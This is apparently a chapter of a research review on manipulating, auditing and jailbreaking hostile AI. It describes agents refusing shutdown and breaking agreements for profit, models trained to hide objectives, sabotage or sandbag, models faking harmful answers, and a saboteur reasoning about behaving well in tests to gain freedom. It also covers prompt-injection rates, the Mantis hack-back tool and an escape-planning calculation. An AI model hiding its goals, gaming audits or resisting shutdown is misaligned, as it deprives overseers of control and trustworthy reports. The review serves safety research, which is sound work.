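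Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 Andon Labs was using agents to run whole shops and cafés. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said he didn't think people could run the vending machine much better. The article also describes a test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, a new agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to get firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that told it to treat a request as officially approved. But it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before.

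This is an improvement, but it's hard to say how large. Claudius had also refused harmful requests from the start. It failed under pressure over prices, and Lichtenberg mentions no attempt to talk Vendo out of its budget. Petersson, who gave the verdict on the vending machine, builds such agents for a living.

One of the journalists also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a person. It refused, and Petersson joked about an instinct for self-preservation. A simpler explanation is that the journalist had no authority over the agent, and a shop that closed whenever a customer asked would be useless. The refusal would be worrying only if Vendo also refused its operator, which the test didn't cover.

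Newer agents can also pursue a commercial goal too hard. In a simulation by Andon Labs, several models ran competing vending machines in San Francisco. Vending Times (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 made the most money, with an average balance of $11,182, and broke 11 agreements. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The comparison with Claudius is loose because these agents faced rival models in a simulation rather than colleagues asking for favours. Still, breaking agreements for profit is not how a friend who wants to be nice would behave. Petersson noted that it is unclear whether the models recognised that they were in an experiment.

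### Prompt injection in 2026

Claudius's customers spoke to it openly, but in a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it from its user's task. A language model receives the task and the web page as one stream of text, so it has to learn which parts are instructions and which are only information.

Developers now train models to make that distinction, and attackers' success rates have dropped sharply. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77 per cent of hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Users who openly tried to override the developer's instructions succeeded in about 0.05 per cent of attempts. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra resisted all but 0.21 per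 cent of hidden instructions. OpenAI generates these attacks with an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also trains its models against that kind of attacker, so people using different methods might succeed more often.

Anthropic reports similar progress. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic says resistance to prompt injection improved more than anything else in its safety tests of Opus 5 as an agent.

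Results are less favourable on Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), where attack success rates in May ranged from 10.7 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models are older than Opus 5 and Astra, so the difference may come partly from the models and partly from the test.

A single-attempt success rate also understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. The Decoder reported that on a Gray Swan benchmark, very strong attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred would be more than 99 per cent, so the model must have withstood some kinds of attack much better than others. Under the same assumption, Astra's 0.21 per cent would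 rise to about 19 per cent after a hundred attempts, though the real figure would probably be lower.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But attackers can no longer easily use hidden text to replace the goals assigned to the best-defended agents of 2026.

### Planted text against an attacking agent

Criminals are the usual users of prompt injection, but defenders can use it too, and this is the closest anyone has come to trying the idea behind the argument from jailbreaks. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built a system called Mantis to protect computers from attacks by language models. Mantis uses decoys to attract the attacking agent. When it detects an automated attack, it plants text in the responses the agent receives. The text makes the agent disrupt its own operation, or even expose the attacker's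 machine to a counterattack. In the experiments, this worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

The result shows that people can defeat a harmful agent through what it reads, even when the agent's operator is working against them. The defenders didn't need access to the model or its instructions. They also didn't need to win the agent over, because stopping it was enough. Planted instructions compete with the assigned goal by exploiting the agent's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads, while decoys only mislead it about its surroundings.

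But someone had told the attacking agents what to break into, and nothing suggests that they wanted to succeed for reasons of their own, as a hostile AI would. The experiments also date from 2024, before developers made most of their progress against prompt injection. The training that stops a web page from hijacking a customer's agent would also help an attacking agent ignore a defender's planted text. Such text might still easily derail criminals' agents that run on older or poorly defended models, but it probably wouldn't easily derail a hostile AI developed from one of the best-defended models.

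The defenders also controlled everything the attacking agent read from their computers. They would lose this advantage against an AI working elsewhere.

### From assigned goals to own goals

In all these cases the agent received its goal as text, and if it lost that goal, it did so because of other text. This shows that assigned goals can be fragile. None of the experiments tested whether the same is true of a system's own goals, which come from what it learned and not from its instructions. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only goals given in a prompt, and they recommend that later work look at goals that models acquire in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values although no prompt had told them to.

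The results give some reason to expect an AI's own goals to be harder to change than goals it was given. Emails to the simulated fund worked best when they appealed to the helpfulness and harmlessness that developers had trained into the models. Claudius gave up its profits out of an eagerness to please that probably came from training, and the same training left it unwilling to help with dangerous substances. In both cases, people turned the agent away from its assigned goal by appealing to what it had learned. To manipulate a hostile AI in the same way, someone would need to find a learned tendency that conflicted with its plans and was strong enough to override them, such as an assistant's leftover habit of compliance.

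The emergency room case is a partial counterexample. Most of the newer models kept following the instruction to put insured patients first while sicker ones died, although their training presumably taught them to care about people's lives. The models may have had no strong goal of saving patients, or they may have treated the deaths as part of an exercise. Either way, what a model learned in training doesn't always override what its operator tells it.

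An agent's tendency to copy its earlier actions is the mechanism most likely to carry over to a hostile AI. It doesn't seem to require the agent to accept a new instruction or even forget its goal, since several models identified the right goal and still failed to act on it. If a hostile language model copied its history in the same way, people who could edit its memory might get more cooperation by inserting a long record of cooperation, whatever the model's goal was. However, the same habit could make the model harder to redirect, because its history would mostly record its own plans. When researchers deleted the profit goal from the system prompt, Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, apparently because they had been doing so before.

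A direct test would first train a model to pursue some harmless outcome, such as low emissions, in many situations without being told to. Researchers could then expose it to the same emails, forged papers and borrowed histories, and afterwards start a new conversation without any of that text. Unlike an assigned goal, which disappears when someone deletes the prompt containing it, a goal stored in the weights should come back in the new conversation, even if the manipulation worked completely in the old one.

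## Deceiving a system that keeps its goals

People who can't change a system's goals may still be able to change its beliefs. The forged company papers did this to Claudius, and the persuasive rewrites that led small models to register a harmful request as harmless may have done it too. People could also get a system to disclose something it would otherwise hide, such as a plan or the location of a copy of itself. Neither approach requires changing the system's goals, so a goal that came back in every new conversation wouldn't prevent either one.

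### Good plans built on false beliefs

The toy calculation of the hostile AI told to surrender its access is one case of a general rule. In the standard model of rational choice, a planner picks the act *a* with the highest expected value:

EV(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Here *U*(*o*) is how much the planner values the outcome *o*, *P*(*o* | *a*) is how likely it thinks the act *a* is to produce that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The goal determines *U*, and a lie changes only *P*.

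Suppose a hostile AI wants to copy itself to a computer that nobody is watching. It can reach two machines, A and B, and it values an unnoticed copy at +10 and a noticed one at −10. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that A is unwatched and a 30 per cent chance that B is, so the expected value of copying itself is 8 for A and −4 for B. Then defenders plant false records that reverse the two estimates, and the AI copies itself to B, where they are waiting. A stronger goal wouldn't have helped, because caring a hundred times as much about escaping would multiply both expected values by a hundred and the AI would still choose B.

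A stable goal can even help the liar, because anyone who knows what a system wants can work out which lie will move it.

Confidence tricks on people work the same way. In a common bank fraud, a caller claims to be from the bank's security team and says that thieves have got into the customer's account, so the customer must move their savings to a "safe" one. The customer still wants to keep the money, and moves it for that reason. Fraudsters press their victims to hurry and tell nobody, because one call to the bank would expose the fraud. A customer who checks the story escapes, regardless of how much they care about the money.

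An AI could be easier or harder to con than a person. Its captors can rerun a conversation until a lie works, which no fraudster can do to a bank customer. But an AI that can search for itself may check claims faster and more patiently than a person. Claudius accepted its forged papers, but *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful model, which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. In a simulated emergency, an employee cited a numbered override rule and demanded that the model deploy another AI model outside the company. It searched the company's documents, found no such rule and refused.

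Careful checking isn't universal, though. Experimenters have given models a false account of the models' own training, and the models acted on it.

### The hidden-objective audit of 2025

Researchers can test how well secrets can be extracted from a model by planting one and asking other people to find it. In "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a whole objective in a model, then gave the model to four teams that didn't know what the objective was.

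The objective concerned reward models, which are AI programs that score another model's answers during training. If a reward model has a flaw, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, training can teach the other model to recommend films to people who didn't ask for them. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit such flaws wherever it could and not to reveal that it was doing so.

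Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the open Llama 3.3 70B, training it in three stages. They first trained it on artificial documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, so that it would believe the flaws were real. Next they rewarded it for exploiting most of these flaws, for instance by adding needless decimal places to numbers. Finally, they had another AI try to make it confess, and trained it to prefer answers that revealed nothing. The model also exploited flaws left out of the second stage. This suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits, which makes it a better stand-in for a system with its own goal than an agent with instructions in its prompt.

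*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four original teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed.

Prompting alone contributed little. The model's training to conceal its objective mainly affected how it answered as the assistant, so the auditors had it write the user's next message or continue a text that described the assistant from outside. The first method revealed something about the flaws in 1.2 per cent of samples and the second in 11.4 per cent. If samples were independent, 20 tries with the second method would produce at least one revealing text about 91 per cent of the time, although an investigator would still have to recognise it among the others. In the rebuilt model,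 both methods revealed the objective before the final stage of training but almost never afterwards.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI investigator later played the same game and found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. The rate rose to 42 per cent when another program pooled the findings of many investigators working in parallel. A single investigator tended to fixate on its first idea. Tools for reading the model's activations and searching its training data were key to finding the objective. The developers had used this game while building the investigator, so its scores may be inflated.

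An outsider trying to question a hostile AI over the internet would lack the developer's access to its training data and activations, and so would be in roughly the same position as the team that failed.

### Extracting simpler secrets

Prompting has worked much better on small, well-defined secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another obeyed a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The third had learned the user's gender and adapted its advice accordingly. A separate, smaller AI then had to guess the secret.

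The best methods made the model continue a prewritten opening, either of its own answer or of the user's next message. With these methods, the guesser correctly guessed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. They worked less well on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed the English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

These rates overstate how well the guesser did. It knew what sort of secret to look for, had five guesses at the coded instruction, and would get the user's gender right half the time by chance. Cywiński and colleagues note that a person might have uncovered these secrets just by talking to the models for a while.

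Reading the activations also improved the guesses, but by less. A model can refuse a direct request for a secret without using the secret, so the activations may contain no sign of it. Investigators would have a better chance of finding the secret while the model is doing something that depends on it. With a hostile AI, that might mean letting it begin to carry out its plan.

### Newer audits and harder targets

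*AuditBench* tests extraction on a larger scale. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

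| What the investigator could use | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations run by an automated tester | 30.9 |
| Chat, and answers given while the model's activations were pushed towards honesty | 22.3 |
| Chat, and answers continued from openings written by a helper AI | 51.6 |
| Chat, and messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2 |
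| Chat, and text the model continued outside the chat format | 58.0 |

Role reversal was particularly good at exposing the favouritism towards Anthropic. When the investigator made the model write the user's lines, the model invented users who said they worked for Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker training against confessing. The investigator had rarely found the favouritism by chat alone.

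But success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. A hostile AI would probably be more like this group, because it would have learned its behaviour by acting and would have reasons to resist questioning.

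Pushing the activations towards honesty made the investigator less successful than it was with chat alone. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, show that bad behaviour drawn out by a prompting attack can be weak evidence that a model was trained to misbehave. They trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review their answers. One advised against its own shutdown, for example, and another left out obvious dangers. They also trained five matching models without the hidden behaviours, then tried ten prompting attacks on all ten models. The attacks drew out the bad behaviour about equally often from both groups, so an investigator who relied on them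 could not have told the groups apart.

A little further training did tell them apart. Kane and colleagues trained each model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small, random fraction of the adjustable weights. They measured

*R* = (behaviour after limited training) / (behaviour after full training)

A model that already has the behaviour somewhere in its weights needs only a small change to show it everywhere, so its *R* should be high, whereas learning the behaviour from nothing requires adjusting more weights. The method also worked on an unmodified model, Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5 per cent of the adjustable weights, *R* was 0.64 for these false claims and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which earlier researchers had been unable to provoke. The team hasn't compared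 the method with others in a realistic audit. To use it, an investigator needs a fair idea of what to look for and, above all, permission to train the model.

Treutlein and colleagues had more success with conversation because their targets weren't trying to hide. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, mixed them with two harmless versions, and ran about 2,100 automated test conversations on each. A researcher who didn't know which was which correctly classified all five within two hours. The automated reports alone exposed only one saboteur, because incriminating conversations with the other two went unnoticed among thousands of merely odd ones.

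Hidden abilities can be harder to detect than hidden aims. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that auditors asked which of five models were hiding their abilities judged at most two of the models correctly.

### From planted secrets to a hostile AI

These results modestly support the suggestion that people could jailbreak a suspect AI into admitting what it had done. Models sometimes disclose what they were trained to conceal, and they disclose more when the questioner gets them to speak as someone other than the assistant. A hostile AI developed from a language model could well have the same weakness.

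However, researchers planted all of these secrets, apart from a few oddities such as Qwen's false claims about code. They used short, narrow training, which other work suggests may leave clearer traces than long and varied training. They also trained most of the models to conceal the secret, but a model can learn to do this without having a reason to. A model that has only learned to dodge certain questions may reveal the secret when asked in an unfamiliar way. A hostile AI that understood why secrecy mattered could recognise an unfamiliar question as a threat and prepare a cover story.

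Revealing an objective doesn't change it, either. The model in the 2025 audit had the same objective after three teams had found it. Its developers could retrain the model or switch it off, but a user who got it to reveal that objective could do neither. Knowing the objective would mainly help the user predict the model's behavior or choose a better lie to tell it.

### Answers that only look harmful

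Extracted information also has to be true. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to more than 80 models and told them they could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving an answer that looked harmful but was deliberately wrong. The prompt included examples of each option and arguments for it.

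Many models often chose to fake their answers. In Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models did so more often. Grok 3 was honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never faked an answer. The researchers couldn't find out why. Turning a model's reasoning on or off made no significant difference, and models that faked answers weren't more likely to lie in general.

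The team then tested how well the models could fake answers when told to. QwQ-32B, for example, explained how to make two chemicals that don't exist. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. Every automated judge the team tried, including Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT, mistook fakes for successful jailbreaks.

This casts some doubt on published counts of jailbreaks, including FAR.AI's, which included answers whether or not they were accurate. The two models FAR.AI jailbroke in bulk, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, come from families that faked answers in 2025. Some of those successes may have been fakes, although Panfilov and colleagues explicitly offered models the option of faking, and models may fake answers less often when nobody suggests it.

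Panfilov and colleagues could detect faked answers from a model's internal activations. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, on facts that a model had been told to present either honestly or dishonestly. They then applied the probes to three open models, each with about 32 billion weights, that they had told to fake answers. The probes flagged 99.6 to 100 per cent of the faked answers and 0.5 to 4.8 per cent of answers to ordinary requests.

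To check that the probes were detecting dishonesty and not just a dangerous subject, the team used arithmetic problems reworded to have harmful themes. If a model could solve a problem in its harmless form but got the harmful version wrong after being told to deceive, the error was probably deliberate. The probes separated deliberate errors from correct answers well in the larger models but poorly in the smaller ones. Pushing QwQ-32B's activations one way along the probe's direction raised deliberate errors to 96 per cent, and pushing them the other way lowered errors to 5 per cent, so the model does use what the probe detects when it deceives. But the probes failed on models whose written reasoning didn't reflect what they were doing, and using a probe requires access to the model's activations.

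An assistant that fakes a recipe for a weapon protects people and has little else to gain. A hostile AI could use the same method to protect its plans. Suppose investigators jailbreak it into naming the server it has broken into, and it names the wrong one. The AI keeps its goal and its secret, while the investigators believe its answer and confidently search the wrong machine. If it had refused, they would at least have known that they had learned nothing.

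How much this matters depends on what people can check for themselves. For example, they can inspect a server but can hardly verify that no other copies of the AI exist. A more capable system would probably lie more convincingly, and people could judge fewer of its claims from the text alone.

### Making a hostile AI doubt its world

Most lies fail if the target can check them. In a series of online posts in 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed avoiding this problem by relying on a question that an AI might never be able to settle: whether its world is real.

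Nelson imagined two futures, one in which people build a friendly AI in 2040 and another in which they accidentally release a rogue AI. The rogue AI's only aim is to work out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware. To deter it, Nelson proposed that people in 2007 commit to having the friendly AI, if it is built, run many simulated worlds containing rogue AIs and let each one finish its calculation only if it spares the simulated people. A real rogue AI couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it might spare the real people to be safe.

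Nelson cited a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga about Dr Evil, a villain in a fortress who learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him in a duplicate fortress. If the duplicate doesn't surrender, he will suffer. Elga argued that Dr Evil can't be confident that he is the original, so he has a reason to surrender. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for a related possibility, in which an AI holds back because it thinks it may be in a simulation whose makers reward good behaviour. This could happen even if no such simulation exists.

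This proposal only requires the AI to be unsure whether the real world is real, whereas ordinary deception requires it to believe something false. The proposal could therefore work even if Mikhail Samin is right that people couldn't convince a very capable AI that a simulation was the real world. But it depends on several assumptions about how the AI thinks.

The AI has to consider the possibility before it acts, and in *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson himself warned that it might destroy the world first. He thought this could still be a partial success if the AI later changed its mind and recreated a world for people to live in. He also accepted that its logic might depart from ideal Bayesian reasoning, the standard way of updating probabilities on evidence. He said the scheme was not foolproof but might serve as a last line of defence.

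The AI also has to find restraint worthwhile. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to being in a test of this kind. Suppose that taking over is worth 1 to it in the real world and nothing in a test. Sparing people costs it *c* in the real world and earns it *w* in a test. The AI does better by sparing people if

*q* × *w* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

If the AI only has to leave the Earth alone and can do its work elsewhere, *c* might be as low as 0.001. With *w* at 1, *q* then has to exceed only about 0.1 per cent. If restraint means staying under human control and giving up 90 per cent of what it wants, *q* has to exceed 47 per cent. If the AI cares only about what happens in the real world, *w* is zero and no amount of doubt will deter it.

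Even a small *q* needs some support, because the commitment is only credible if the AI thinks people might have built the friendly AI and kept their promise. Someone else could also be running simulations that reward the opposite behaviour, and the AI would have no obvious way of knowing which kind is more common. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, a later development of the idea, is written for an AI to find. It argues that such tests probably have an unknown number of nested levels. An AI that broke out of one level could then never be sure that it had reached the real world, but it couldn't infer from this what the makers of the outermost level want.

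Critics of Nelson's posts raised a more strategic objection. A rogue AI that foresees such threats has a reason to modify itself, before it looks at the outside world, so that it can't understand them. Anyone who later simulates that AI will find it already immune, so the threat is pointless. One reply was that people could carry out the threat anyway, and an AI that expected this would gain nothing from immunity. Nelson answered that the objection works only if a simulation counts as a threat and every AI chooses to ignore threats from everyone, even people it considers irrational. Other participants reworked the scheme as a bargain in which friendly and rogue AIs simulate one another and each gives up something in the worlds it controls. A bargain gives the AI less reason to modify itself this way, but it requires even more sophisticated reasoning on both sides.

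Nobody has tested deterrence of this kind on a hostile AI, but Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur came close to showing the mechanism on a small scale. In its private reasoning about the override rule, it noted that deploying the other model without permission could cause a security incident, which would serve its goal. It then considered whether the situation was a test, and reasoned that if so, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It looked up the rule, did not find it, and refused. This is one transcript from a model that researchers had trained to sabotage, and the rule's absence may have influenced the model as much as its doubt about whether the situation was real.

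If doubt did restrain the model, it did so because behaving well served the model's bad goal. An AI that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will tend to pass its audits. If people respond by giving it more freedom, a takeover becomes easier and more valuable, and the same amount of doubt may no longer deter it.

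## Whether jailbreaks get harder as models become more capable

A hostile AI would be most dangerous if it were more capable than the people trying to stop it. Premise 3 of the argument from jailbreaks is that AI systems would remain vulnerable to jailbreaks at that level of capability, so people could still manipulate a hostile one. Researchers can't test this on an AI that doesn't exist yet, but they can set weak attackers against strong models and measure how often the attacks work.

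### Weak attackers against strong models

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used AI models as both attackers and targets, which let them measure the capability of both with the same test. They used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing earns about 0.11.

The team tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The 29 targets ranged from very small open models to OpenAI's o3, and 22 of the open models also served as attackers. Models with safety training usually refuse to help attack other models, so the team first trained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to stop them refusing. This changed their exam scores by at most 4 percentage points.

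The attackers used four published methods that imitate human red-teamers. Two repeatedly revise a request in response to the target's replies, one uses a collection of persuasion strategies, and one escalates gradually over a conversation. An attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and succeeded on a request if any try worked.

Attackers' average success rate rose almost linearly with their capability, measured by exam score. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak. The highest success rate against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached that of the best attacker, about 0.62, and fell quickly beyond it. A curve of this shape explained 83 per cent of the variation between targets, but only after the team left out four early Llama models that were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted.

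Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology, and less strongly with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion and psychological insight help, though a correlation can't establish this. The attackers did better on a second set of requests, which concerned catastrophic risks and were unambiguously harmful, and the trend with capability was similar.

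### The capability gap

The capability gap is the difference in general ability between attacker and target. Subtracting one exam score from the other would treat a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 like a rise from 0.89 to 0.99, although the second removes nearly all the remaining errors. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score *p* to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, before subtracting:

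logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

On this scale, the rise from 0.20 to 0.30 is an increase of 0.54, and the rise from 0.89 to 0.99 is an increase of 2.50. The gap is zero when the attacker and target are equally capable and negative when the target is more capable.

For each target, the team then fitted a straight line to the logit of the attack success rate:

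logit(success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. The slope *k* determines how quickly success falls as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker. These curves fitted less well than the one across targets, and on average accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in success.

To forecast how well people would do against future models, the team treated a human red-teamer as an attacker with a score of 0.898. That score has a logit of 2.18, and a target score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, so the gap (attacker minus target) is about −0.77.

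The success rate this implies is harder to determine. The forecast uses *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. If *b* is the intercept, as in the formula, people would succeed 11 per cent of the time. But in the paper's appendix, most of the individual targets have positive intercepts, and typical values give a rate of about 50 per cent. The figures would agree if −0.79 were instead the gap at which half of the attacks succeed. The table shows both readings.

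| Target's score | Gap | Success if −0.79 is the intercept (per cent) | Success if −0.79 is the halfway point (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.898 | 0 | 31 | 80 |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7 | 6 |

Success falls steeply on either reading. The paper concludes that human red-teaming will lose effectiveness once models surpass human-level capability.

### Reasons to doubt the forecast

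The forecast represents a human attacker only by an exam score of 0.898. Someone with that score may still be bad at jailbreaking, and skilled jailbreakers may score lower because they know little law or chemistry. People also learn as they go and reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge their four methods don't fully capture.

The curve also fits poorly for some of the most capable targets, which matter most for a forecast about future models. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation, and the slopes were 1.01 and 1.18, well below the 1.73 in the forecast. Moving from a target at the human's level to one at 0.99 would divide the odds of success by about 11 with a slope of 1, but by about 66 with a slope of 1.73. Every attacker was weaker than these two targets, so the data cover only one end of their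 curves.

Safety training also complicates the comparison. According to the fitted curves, an attacker exactly as capable as its target would succeed about 2 per cent of the time against Llama 2 7B and 94 per cent against the far more capable Qwen 2.5 72B. The curve for Llama 2 fits poorly, but the gap is very large and runs against the general trend. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's training made it refuse too readily, even when requests were harmless. The fourth exception, Llama 3 8B, was apparently trained against attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend again.

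If safety training can make a weak model this robust, it may also partly explain why strong models are robust. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have probably put more work into training them to refuse. Companies rarely publish how much they spend on safety training, so the team used the exam score as a stand-in for the target's defences as well as its ability. The study therefore can't show how well capability alone would protect a model that nobody had trained to refuse.

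The same results suggest that a human attacker who would struggle alone is likely to succeed with a capable AI assistant. Panfilov and colleagues warn that stronger open models will endanger systems already in use. They also found that better attack methods still worked at larger capability gaps between attacker and target. Training a weak model specifically to jailbreak others might help it beat stronger targets, though attackers trained on one target have often done poorly against newer ones.

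Attackers can also practise on weak models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes how jailbreaks found on small open models worked directly on leading systems. Someone with access to a model's internals can also run a computer search for an optimised attack string, which Panfilov and colleagues say usually works better than attacks written by language models. But neither method helps much if the AI assistant is hostile or deliberately does a poor job.

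### How long experts need

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares how long the institute's experts took to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got it to answer harmful biology requests in general. On the later one, finding a universal jailbreak took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new technique.

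That is a large change, but it concerns two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to find, even on the same model. The institute's universal jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Later results don't show another fortyfold increase. The Decoder reports that the institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for malicious cyber requests took six hours. The institute often needed only hours in each round against GPT-5.6, using inside information about the safeguards. These figures aren't directly comparable, because cybersecurity is a different domain from biology and the testers had different access. The institute doesn't seem to have published a comparable time for GPT-6 Astra.

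Hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of the total effort a jailbreak takes if programs do most of the searching. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The institute also looked for the trend that Panfilov and colleagues found, using results from a public competition to attack AI agents. It compared each model's score on GPQA, another standard test of ability, with how well the model withstood the attacks. Ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into defences. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the cost of jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold, which fits that view.

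The two findings may not conflict as much as they seem to. Panfilov and colleagues compared models of very different ability, from some that scored little better than guessing to the best of early 2025. If the models in the competition were closer in ability, differences in safety training would matter more. And if the people in the competition were still better at manipulation than the models were at resisting it, the models hadn't yet reached the point where attack success falls quickly, and the sharp drop could still come. But it is equally possible that the drop in the first study depended on AI attackers that were less inventive than people.

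### Where the added difficulty comes from

An escaped hostile AI would no longer have its developer's filters around it, so it matters whether jailbreaks have become harder because the models themselves resist them better or because the filters block more of them.

The institute's times measure whole products rather than models alone. It credits the improvement partly to safety training, and partly to real-time monitoring and companies' efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks quickly. Monitoring can become a weak point as models improve, because a capable model may understand a language or code that a less capable monitor doesn't. An attacker can then send the model messages that the monitor can't interpret.

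For GPT-5.6, most of the protection against OpenAI's best automated jailbreak came from outside the model. OpenAI then worked harder on the models themselves. In September 2026 it reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new safety training and says it also holds over longer tasks. Astra is also more capable than Sol, which may have helped, but the figures don't separate the effect of capability from that of training.

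Refusal training of this kind might protect a hostile AI less than it protects Astra, because training a model not to write malicious software doesn't obviously stop it from revealing its own plans. But some of the skills could carry over. A model that has learned to notice manipulation in a long conversation might also notice when investigators try to manipulate it. Newer agents already resist goal drift better than older ones did. A hostile AI could also build its own filters, for instance by having a second copy of itself read incoming messages first.

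A hostile AI would be surer to keep its general ability than any other possible source of protection, but the evidence that ability protects against jailbreaks is the weakest. The capability-gap study couldn't separate the effects of ability from those of safety training, and the institute found almost no connection between ability and robustness. The attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, also showed that skill at a task doesn't guarantee robustness.

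### What the 2023 theorem proves

Some people think it has already been proved mathematically that jailbreaks will persist. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Yotam Wolf and colleagues studied training that makes an unwanted behaviour rarer without removing it. They proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompts bring out the behaviour, and that it becomes more likely as these prompts get longer. They saw a practical demonstration in the ChatGPT jailbreaks of the time, in which users got the model to act as a malicious persona.

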